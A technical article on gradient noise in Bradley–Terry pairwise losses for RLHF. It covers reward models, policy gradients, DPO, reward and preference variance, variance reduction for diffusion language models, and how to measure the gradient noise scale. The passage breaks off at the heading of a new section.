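# Gradient variance and instability in Bradley–Terry preference losses for RLHF, and the alternatives

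## The Bradley–Terry model and where its loss enters RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF in the later part of a model's training. A developer first trains a network to predict text and fine-tunes it on example answers. Comparisons between answers then shape the model's tone, format and other qualities that are hard to specify. Current recipes often add reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check, so RLHF is now one of several components.

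Most RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of how people choose, and on the loss function that follows from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual RLHF procedure as complex and often unstable, and this pairwise loss is one possible cause. Its role is harder to investigate because its gradient updates a different model in each of the two main training pipelines, and because researchers use "variance" for at least three quantities, one of which is noise and two of which can be useful.

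The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ are the network's parameters. The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen ($y_w$, for winner) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single-number score $r(x,y)$. The margin $m$ of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

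### From a comparison to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model is much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s. Chess ratings use it too, on a different scale. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r_i}$, the probability depends only on a difference:

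$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_j-r_i}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad\text{with the sigmoid function }\;\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

(The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of three or more items.)

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The method also allowed for a constant chance of rater error, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Without that allowance, the predicted chance that a rater picks the worse clip approaches zero as the difference in reward between the clips grows.

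*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and every pair in a ranking became a training comparison. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the labels themselves are noisy. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this disagreement only as a margin close to zero. It treats the disagreement as chance, whether the raters were careless or wanted different things.

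To fit the scores, a developer maximises the probability of the observed choices. This is the same as minimising, for each pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr).$$

The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one score at the response's final token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this architecture and loss as standard. The loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, when the two responses have equal scores, and it approaches zero as the margin in favor of the preferred response grows.

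The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the margin between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, the data cannot determine the zero of the scale. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero themselves by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers had a mean score of 0. The constant added to both scores can even differ from one prompt to the next. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences, and the same best policy under RLHF's usual objective, whenever their difference depends on the prompt alone. Their own method relies on this property.

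### The gradient of one pair

Write $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\underbrace{\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)}_{\text{prediction error}}\;\underbrace{\bigl(\nabla_\phi r(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r(x,y_l)\bigr)}_{\text{difference of score gradients}}.$$

The prediction error is the reward model's probability that the rater would prefer the rejected response. The difference of score gradients is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

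If two responses have scores 1 and 0 and the rater chose the one with score 1, the predicted probability of that choice is $\sigma(1)=0.73$, the prediction error is 0.27, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were free parameters, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the first by 0.027 and lower the second by the same amount, increasing the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.742. If the rater had chosen the other response, the error would be 0.73, the loss would be 1.31, and the step would be 2.7 times as large, in the opposite direction.

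In a real network, nearly every parameter affects both scores, so the difference between their gradients can be large or small for reasons that have little to do with how wrong the prediction was. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that, for the last linear layer, this difference equals the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Two answers that differ only by a logical error can have almost the same representation, in which case they produce a much weaker update than a pair with the same prediction error but very different wording.

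### A reward model, then a policy gradient

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps, and the pairwise loss appears in only one of them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then ran reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. In that last step the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. Its objective, in the usual form, is

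$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate, and a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.

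Text consists of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the score through a sampled response. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem. They sample a response, score it, and use the estimate

$$\hat g=\bigl(R(x,y)-b(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training makes responses with rewards above the baseline $b(x)$ more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. The baseline is usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting it can reduce the gradient's variance considerably without changing its expected value. Rafailov and colleagues warn that without such a normalising term, the policy gradient can have high variance and make learning unstable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains another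 network, the value model, to provide the baseline.

This formula contains no preference pairs, and InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The gradient noise in this stage comes instead from basing each update on a small sample of the enormous set of possible responses, and from multiplying each sampled response's contribution by its score.

Errors in the scores also matter, and their effect depends on the kind of error. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient estimator, random reward errors with a mean of zero leave the expected gradient correct but add to its variance. A frozen reward model mostly makes a different kind of error. It gives the same wrong score every time the same response comes up, and more samples do not average that away. Label noise from the pairwise stage reaches the policy mainly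 in this form, so the policy's updates can look smooth while they move toward a distorted target.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the KL-penalised objective above and solve it exactly. For a single prompt, dividing by $\beta$ and changing the sign turns it into

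$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not involve $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is of little direct use, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Solving the definition for the reward, however, gives

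$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels in the margin. What remains contains only probabilities that a developer can compute. Putting the policy under training in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

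$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$ is the implicit reward. It takes the place of the reward model's score, and the gradient has the same shape as before, with $\hat m$ for the difference between the two implicit rewards:

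$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat m)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr).$$

When training starts from the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, so all pairs begin with zero margin and a prediction error of 1/2 (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). The pairs' gradient weights start to differ only as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

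At the default $\beta=0.1$, implicit rewards of 1 and 0 mean that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, since the start of training. The prediction error is still 0.27. Implicit rewards of −1 and −2 would give the same loss, although both responses would have become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports runs in which both probabilities fall as the margin improves. A fall in the chosen response's probability while the margin improves is called likelihood displacement.

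The derivation shows that the two pipelines share an ideal solution. It does not show that they approach it by the same route, or that they end at the same policy with a finite dataset and an imperfect network. Their sources of noise certainly differ:

| Stage | What the gradient updates | What stays fixed | Where the noise in the gradient comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | Reward model | The dataset of pairs | Which pairs enter the batch; inconsistent labels |
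| Policy-gradient training | Policy, and in PPO a value model | Reward model, reference model | Which prompts and responses come up; random error in the scores |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model, the dataset of pairs | Which pairs enter the batch; inconsistent labels |

In DPO, a mistaken label affects the policy directly, whereas in the first pipeline it does so only through the reward model, where many other pairs may outweigh it. But standard DPO doesn't sample new responses from the policy during training, which removes the main source of noise in a policy gradient.

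### Gradient variance, reward variance and preference variance

Gradient variance measures how much a gradient estimate varies across random samples of prompts, responses and labels. For an estimate $\hat g$ with mean $g$, it is $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-g\|^2$. For the pair with scores 1 and 0, suppose that raters choose the first response 73% of the time, exactly as the reward model predicts. Then 73% of the labels push the margin up with weight 0.27, and the other 27% push it down with weight 0.73. The average update is zero, as it should be, but every individual label produces a nonzero update. Larger batches reduce this noise because the variance of an average of independent samples is inversely proportional to the number of samples.

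Reward variance is a property of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a given prompt and policy as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr],$$

which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses. They add a footnote to keep it apart from the variance of gradient estimates. No choice of batch size alters it. If it is zero, all the responses that the policy is likely to give have the same score, and the reward offers no reason to favour any of them.

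Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a set amount of expected reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance at the start. A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises the lower bound tenfold, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. Their proof assumes exact gradients with no sampling noise, so this slowness is a separate problem from gradient variance. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language-model agents, gives a related bound, in which the part of a prompt's gradient that comes from the task reward is at most proportional to the square root of that prompt's reward variance.

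These results show that too little spread is harmful, but a wide spread is not necessarily good. Adding random numbers to the scores, for example, would increase reward variance and make training worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) splits the observed variance within a group of responses into the variance of the true reward and the average variance of the measurement error, and only the first is useful for training the policy.

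Multiplying every score and $\beta$ by 10 makes both the reward variance and the variance of the policy-gradient estimate 100 times larger, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise the scores before comparing reward models.

Preference variance carries the idea over to DPO. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample two responses from the policy, compute the Bradley–Terry probability that the first beats the second, and take the variance of that probability over many such draws:

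$$\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]=\mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[\sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y_i)-\hat r(x,y_j)\bigr)\bigr].$$

By symmetry, the mean probability is one half, so the variance lies between 0 and 0.25. To select training data in practice, they replace the implicit reward with scores from a fixed external reward model.

Preference variance and reward variance are closely related. When the gaps between scores are small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and the preference variance is about one eighth of the reward variance. When the gaps are large, the preference variance levels off. Gaps of 10 and 20 both give a probability near 1, although the larger gap corresponds to four times the reward variance. To explain the difference between the two measures, Guo and colleagues instead suggest that a prompt whose responses all receive high and very similar rewards could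 have low preference variance and high reward variance. This appears to be a mistake, since very similar rewards have low variance by definition.

Their case for treating preference variance as signal rests on a theorem and experiments. The theorem bounds the size of a prompt's DPO gradient by a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, computed with the policy's own implicit rewards. As stated, it cannot apply to the first step of ordinary DPO training. All implicit rewards are zero at that step, so the preference variance is also zero, but each pair still has a prediction error of 1/2 and consistent labels produce a nonzero gradient.

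The experiment provides better support. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on the 10% of prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset with the highest preference variance, as measured by an external reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, the trained model had a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% after training on the whole dataset. Corrected for answer length, the win rates were 34.3% and 32.5%. The differences are small, but training on the selected prompts required only a tenth of the labels.

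## Estimating the noise in a pairwise gradient

A rater who compares two responses gives one yes-or-no answer, which carries very little information. The answer's effect on the gradient is easy to calculate for a single pair.

### One label

Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters prefer response A to response B, while the model predicts that a fraction $q=\sigma(m)$ will, where $m$ is A's score minus B's. Let $z$ be 1 if the rater who happens to label the pair picks A, and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss then pushes the margin $m$ by an amount proportional to $z-q$: up by $1-q$ if the rater picks A, down by $q$ if not. Over the choice of rater,

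$$\mathbb{E}[z-q]=p-q,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[z-q]=p(1-p).$$

Only the mean depends on the model, so training can shrink the average push but not the variance.

Take $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$, a mild preference that the model has not learned yet. The average push is $+0.1$. Each individual push is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, with a standard deviation of 0.49, and four labels in ten push the wrong way. The average of $n$ labels has a standard error of $0.49/\sqrt n$, so the mean lies two standard errors from zero when

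$$n=\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{(p-q)^2}=\frac{4\times0.24}{0.01}=96.$$

With 96 labels, the average points the wrong way about 2% of the time. The number of labels needed depends strongly on the raters' preference rate and the model's current prediction. If 90% of raters prefer A, three labels are enough. At the original preference rate, if the model has already moved halfway, to $q=0.55$, detecting the remaining error takes 384 labels.

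Preference datasets rarely contain 96 labels for one pair, and many contain only one, so the averaging has to happen across pairs. This works only to the extent that different pairs push the network's parameters in similar directions. Noise therefore averages out well for a quality that separates the responses in thousands of pairs, but much less for one that matters in only twenty. If every pair had been equally clear, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would imply $p\approx0.84$, and about five labels would be enough for an untrained model. Real datasets mix obvious pairs with near ties, which need far more labels.

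### Direction and weight

The DPO gradient of one pair is $-\beta\,w\,d$, where the weight $w$ is the prediction error and the vector $d$ is the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients. A mini-batch averages $B$ such gradients, which divides the variance by $B$ if the pairs are drawn independently.

Now assume that $w$ and $d$ are independent of each other. The variance of their product, summed over all parameters, is

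$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2-\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\|\mathbb{E}[d]\|^2.$$

Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2$ and collecting terms gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g]=\frac{\beta^2}{B}\Bigl(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(d)}_{\text{direction term}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2}_{\text{weight term}}\Bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(d)$ is the sum of the variances of $d$'s entries.

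*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) starts from this split and uses it to argue for showing a model its training pairs in a particular order. The paper's main formula leaves out $\beta^2$ and $1/B$, though a later proposition restores the batch size. The proof also counts the product of the two variances twice, because it adds the product as a third term when $\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2$ already includes it. Neither slip affects the basic idea.

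When DPO training begins, all pairs have the same weight, so the weight term is zero and all the noise comes from the direction. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, confirmed that the gradient at this point is proportional to $\beta$ by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.01. The size of the first gradient, divided by $\beta$, was constant to within about 2%. Since $\beta$ multiplies the signal and the noise equally, changing it doesn't change their ratio at the first step.

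The weight term appears once the margins spread out. If half the pairs have a margin of 3 and the other half are still at 0, the weights are 0.05 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.27 and a variance of 0.05. When the average of $d$ is small compared with its values for individual pairs, as is normal for noisy gradients, the weight term accounts for about 40% of the total variance.

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that $w$ and $d$ are independent. Li and colleagues defend it with the low correlation (0.12 on UltraFeedback) between a prompt's complexity and how easily its two responses can be told apart, and they estimate that the neglected covariance terms are less than 8% of the variance in their experiments. But that low correlation doesn't establish independence, because $w$ and $d$ both depend on the label. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses $d$ and turns $w$ into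 $1-w$. For a pair with scores 1 and 0, whose raters pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, the label calculation gives a variance of $p(1-p)\|d\|^2 = 0.197\|d\|^2$. The two-term formula gives $0.164\|d\|^2$, which is 17% too low.

At a margin of zero, the two calculations agree exactly. Swapping the responses then reverses $d$ but leaves the weight at 1/2, so all of the label noise is in the direction term.

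### Noise across a grid of prompts and pairs

Li and colleagues also measured gradients directly. They trained an ordinary DPO model on UltraFeedback for one epoch and sorted its pairs by two properties. To get a prompt's complexity, they sampled ten responses, computed each one's perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, here Llama-2-7B), and took the standard deviation. A pair's distinguishability is the absolute gap between the quality scores that a judge model gives its two responses. They cut each property into thirds and computed the variance of the gradient norm in each of the nine cells, averaging over five training seeds. In units of $10^{-4}$:

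| | Low distinguishability | Middle | High distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| **Middle complexity** | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| **High complexity** | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

The largest variance is 5.4 times the smallest. Variance is about 3 times as high for complex prompts as for simple ones, and it increases by a factor of 1.7 to 2 from left to right.

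The variance of the gradient's norm differs from the variance in the formula because the norm measures the gradient's length, not its direction. A thousand gradients of equal length pointing in different directions would have zero norm variance but would make training extremely noisy. The grid therefore shows where gradients vary most in size, but it doesn't test the decomposition.

The order of the table's columns is also unclear. Li and colleagues write that pairs of similar quality have noisy weights, so a curriculum should begin with highly distinguishable pairs to keep the noise down. In the table, however, variance rises with distinguishability. A likely explanation is that the columns are ranks, because later in the paper they number the thirds so that a low rank means a clear preference. If so, the "low" column holds the clearest pairs and the measurement agrees with the text. However,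 they do not label the columns as ranks, and they discuss the table only in terms of moving from low to high.

Even with the columns reversed, the mechanism that Li and colleagues propose would not work. They argue that when two responses are about equally good, the margin fluctuates near zero, so the weight swings between values near 0 and 1. But a margin near zero puts the weight near 0.5. Margins between −0.5 and 0.5 give weights between 0.38 and 0.62, whose variance cannot exceed 0.015. For a weight to reach 0.1 or 0.9, the margin has to reach ±2.2. At their $\beta$ of 0.1, the log-odds of the two responses would have to shift by 22 from the start of training. Gradients are noisy near ties because the labels there are closest to 50/50, and this noise enters through the gradient's direction.

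If the columns are ranks, a more ordinary explanation fits the numbers. DPO quickly learns the clear pairs, so their weights fall and their gradients shrink, while the near ties keep weights around 0.5. An average weight of 0.35 on the clear pairs would halve the variance of the norm, but it would also shrink the useful part of the gradient. If the columns are raw distinguishability scores, the more likely cause is that clearly different responses also tend to have very different representations, which makes $d$ longer. Response length could contribute in either case, and Li and colleagues list it among the factors their two axes may miss.

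The curriculum itself outperforms standard DPO in their experiments. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, standard DPO has a length-corrected win rate of 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their best fixed ordering, which moves diagonally from simple prompts with clear preferences to complex prompts with unclear ones, reaches 35.1%, and using the model's own validation loss to determine the order reaches 35.6%. The same staged training with pairs assigned at random gets 27.8%, so the gain comes from the ordering. Human annotators preferred the diagonal curriculum's answers in 58.3% of comparisons and standard DPO's in 27.0%.

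The results are good evidence that the ordering helps, but it is doubtful that reduced gradient noise produces the gain. In the paper's measurements, prompt complexity accounts for more of the variation than distinguishability, so if noise reduction were the cause, ordering by complexity alone should help more. It barely helps, at 29.3%, while ordering by distinguishability alone reaches 32.1%. The pattern is the same on the OpenAssistant dataset, where ordering by complexity reaches 24.8% and ordering by distinguishability 27.5%, compared with 24.2% for standard DPO. A curriculum also postpones the noisy pairs without removing them.

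### When the log-probabilities are themselves estimates

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the DPO margin can be computed exactly for any given pair. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order, and calculating the exact probability of the finished text would take an impractical amount of compute.

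Training code uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead. It draws a masking level $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden tokens, and divides by $t$. The ELBO is the average of this quantity over all levels and all ways of masking, and it is never larger than the true log-probability. In practice the code averages a handful of draws. DPO needs four of these estimates per pair, because it compares the policy with the reference model on both responses:

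$$\hat s=\beta\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}_{\theta}(y_w)-\widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\bigr)-\beta\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}_{\theta}(y_l)-\widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\bigr).$$

*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the resulting gradient variance as $(V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{est}})/B$. The $V_{\text{data}}$ term comes from which pairs enter the batch, as in any DPO run. The $V_{\text{est}}$ term comes from the random masks and is zero for an ordinary language model.

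The random masks also cause bias, because the estimated margin passes through a curved function. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the estimate is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The correct weight is 0.12, but the two possible weights average 0.26, so the pair gets more than twice the weight it should. A larger batch does not reduce this bias.

Zhu and colleagues bound the estimation part of the gradient's variance by the variance of the margin's gradient plus a constant times the variance of the estimated margin. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which trains on individually rated responses, gives a similar bound made up of score-gradient noise and weight noise.

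Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), has three parts:

- It uses more draws per ELBO, eight by default, which makes preference training about eight times as expensive.
- It gives every draw its own masking level. With $n_t$ levels and $n_y$ masks per level, the variance of an ELBO estimate is $V_t/n_t+V_y/(n_t n_y)$, where $V_t$ is the variance between levels and $V_y$ the average variance within a level. For a fixed number of draws, one mask per level is always the best choice.
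- It uses the same levels and masks for the policy and the reference model. The two networks are similar, so their errors on the same masked text are similar too, and most of the error cancels in the subtraction. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, though statisticians would more often call it common random numbers.

None of this changes the average of the estimated margin. To measure the effect, they took 128 preference pairs, repeated the estimate eight times for each, and recorded the gradient of one layer as a stand-in for the whole network. They also trained a model with each setting and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and Arena-Hard (difficult user requests, with a model as judge):

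| Levels × masks per level | Shared masks | Variance of margin | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

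In the last row, without shared masks, the variance of the margin rises a thousandfold, but the variance of the gradient rises only about fourfold. The reference model is frozen, so its errors drop out when we differentiate the margin and affect the gradient only through the weight, which stays between 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 47, the margin pushes the weight to nearly 0 or nearly 1 almost at random. Li and colleagues described this situation for near ties, and it does occur here. The average weight is then about 1/2 whatever the true margin, so it no longer distinguishes the pairs the model already gets right from those it gets wrong.

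Even so, the damage to the finished model was modest. HumanEval fell by four points and GSM8K by less than one, while Arena-Hard rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data, but the scores have no error bars, so the rise could also be chance. Among the settings with shared masks, lower variance mostly goes with better scores, most clearly on GSM8K.

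The final model, LLaDA 1.5, was trained for one epoch on 350,000 preference pairs, starting from the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA Instruct. GSM8K rose from 78.6 to 83.3, HumanEval from 49.4 to 52.4 and Arena-Hard from 10.0 to 14.3, while the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 37.0 to 35.7. The gains reflect both preference training and lower noise, since the starting model had no preference training. The single-draw run, which helps separate the two effects, achieved 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained on Arena-Hard but only 1.5 of the 4.7 on GSM8K.

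Later methods reduce the same noise in other ways. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) traces most of the ELBO's variance to the random choice of masking level and proposes integrating over the levels deterministically instead of drawing them at random. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) keeps the shared masks and pairs each mask with its complement, so every token is hidden exactly once. For models that generate text in blocks, He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2026), in *See Every Block Once*, evaluate each block once instead of sampling blocks at random, which removes the variance from block selection without adding bias. *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) says the LLaDA 1.5 approach reduces only the noise from mask patterns. That seems too narrow, because spreading the draws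 over more levels also reduces $V_t/n_t$, the noise from the levels.

### Measuring the noise in a training run

The gradient norm that most training software logs is a poor measure of noise because it mixes signal with noise. Kruzhilov also points out that it describes the batch average, in which different pairs' gradients partly cancel, rather than the typical gradient of one pair. Preference variance is not a substitute for a noise measurement either, since the theorem of Guo and colleagues concerns the size of a prompt's gradient.

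Gradients at two batch sizes are enough to separate the signal from the noise. Let $G$ be the true gradient and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of single-pair gradients. A batch of $b$ pairs has an expected squared norm of $\|G\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/b$. Measuring the squared norms $N_{\text{small}}$ and $N_{\text{big}}$ at batch sizes $b$ and $B$ gives two equations, with the solution

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\approx\frac{N_{\text{small}}-N_{\text{big}}}{1/b-1/B},\qquad \|G\|^2\approx\frac{B\,N_{\text{big}}-b\,N_{\text{small}}}{B-b}.$$

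The ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\|G\|^2$ is the gradient noise scale, which Sam McCandlish and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the batch size at which noise and signal contribute equally to the squared norm. For example, suppose eight processors handle eight pairs each, their separate gradients have an average squared norm of 5.0, and the averaged gradient has a squared norm of 1.5. Then $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)=32$, $\|G\|^2=1$, and the noise scale is 32 pairs. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that both norms are available without extra overhead when training runs on several processors, because each processor computes its own gradient before the software averages them.

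For a pairwise loss, the whole procedure could go as follows.

1. Freeze a checkpoint and switch off dropout. Record gradients before any clipping and before the optimiser rescales them. If several pairs share a prompt, keep them together and count prompts instead of pairs, because their gradients are not independent.
2. Compute the two squared norms on many batches. Average the estimates of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ and $\|G\|^2$ separately and divide only at the end. A single batch can easily give a negative value for $\|G\|^2$. During live training, Aach and colleagues use a moving average for each.
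3. Log the mean and variance of the weight $w$, which cost nothing. In DPO, the variance should be zero at the first step, and anything else points to a bug or to a policy that differs from its reference model. To split the noise into direction and weight, record single-pair gradients for a few hundred pairs. One layer may be enough: *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) finds that a transformer's small normalisation layers can predict the noise scale of the whole network.
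4. Estimate the label noise by averaging $q(1-q)\|d\|^2$ over those pairs, with an extra factor of $\beta^2$ for DPO. This is valid only if the model's predicted probabilities match how often raters really choose each response, so it is worth collecting fresh labels for a sample. For a diffusion model, repeat the same pairs with new masks. The variation within a pair is estimation noise.
5. Check the result by plotting the gradient norm against batch size on logarithmic axes. Where noise dominates, the slope is close to −1/2. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, found a slope of −0.47 between 64 and 1,024 prompts per batch, and a flatter curve at the largest batches. They were training with a policy gradient, but the arithmetic is the same for pairs.

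A large noise scale does not by itself mean that a larger batch would help. The theory connecting the two assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions, and language-model training satisfies neither assumption. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that in the pretraining of two OLMo models, the noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller than the largest batch size that left the loss unharmed. Aach and colleagues also saw the noise scale of one language model change by nearly a factor of ten when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and 16, so comparisons between runs need well-tuned learning rates and similar losses.

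Merrill and colleagues propose a direct test instead. They start several short runs from one checkpoint, with batches $k$ times as large and, for the Adam optimiser, a learning rate $\sqrt k$ times as high, and compare the losses after the same amount of data. For preference training, accuracy on held-out pairs is a sensible second measure. If the runs with larger batches do no better after equally many updates, sampling noise was not limiting the model's progress.

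## Training a reward model on pairs

Larger batches average out the noise in a pairwise gradient, but pairs whose two responses have similar representations still get weaker updates than other pairs with equally wrong predictions.

### The length of one pair's gradient

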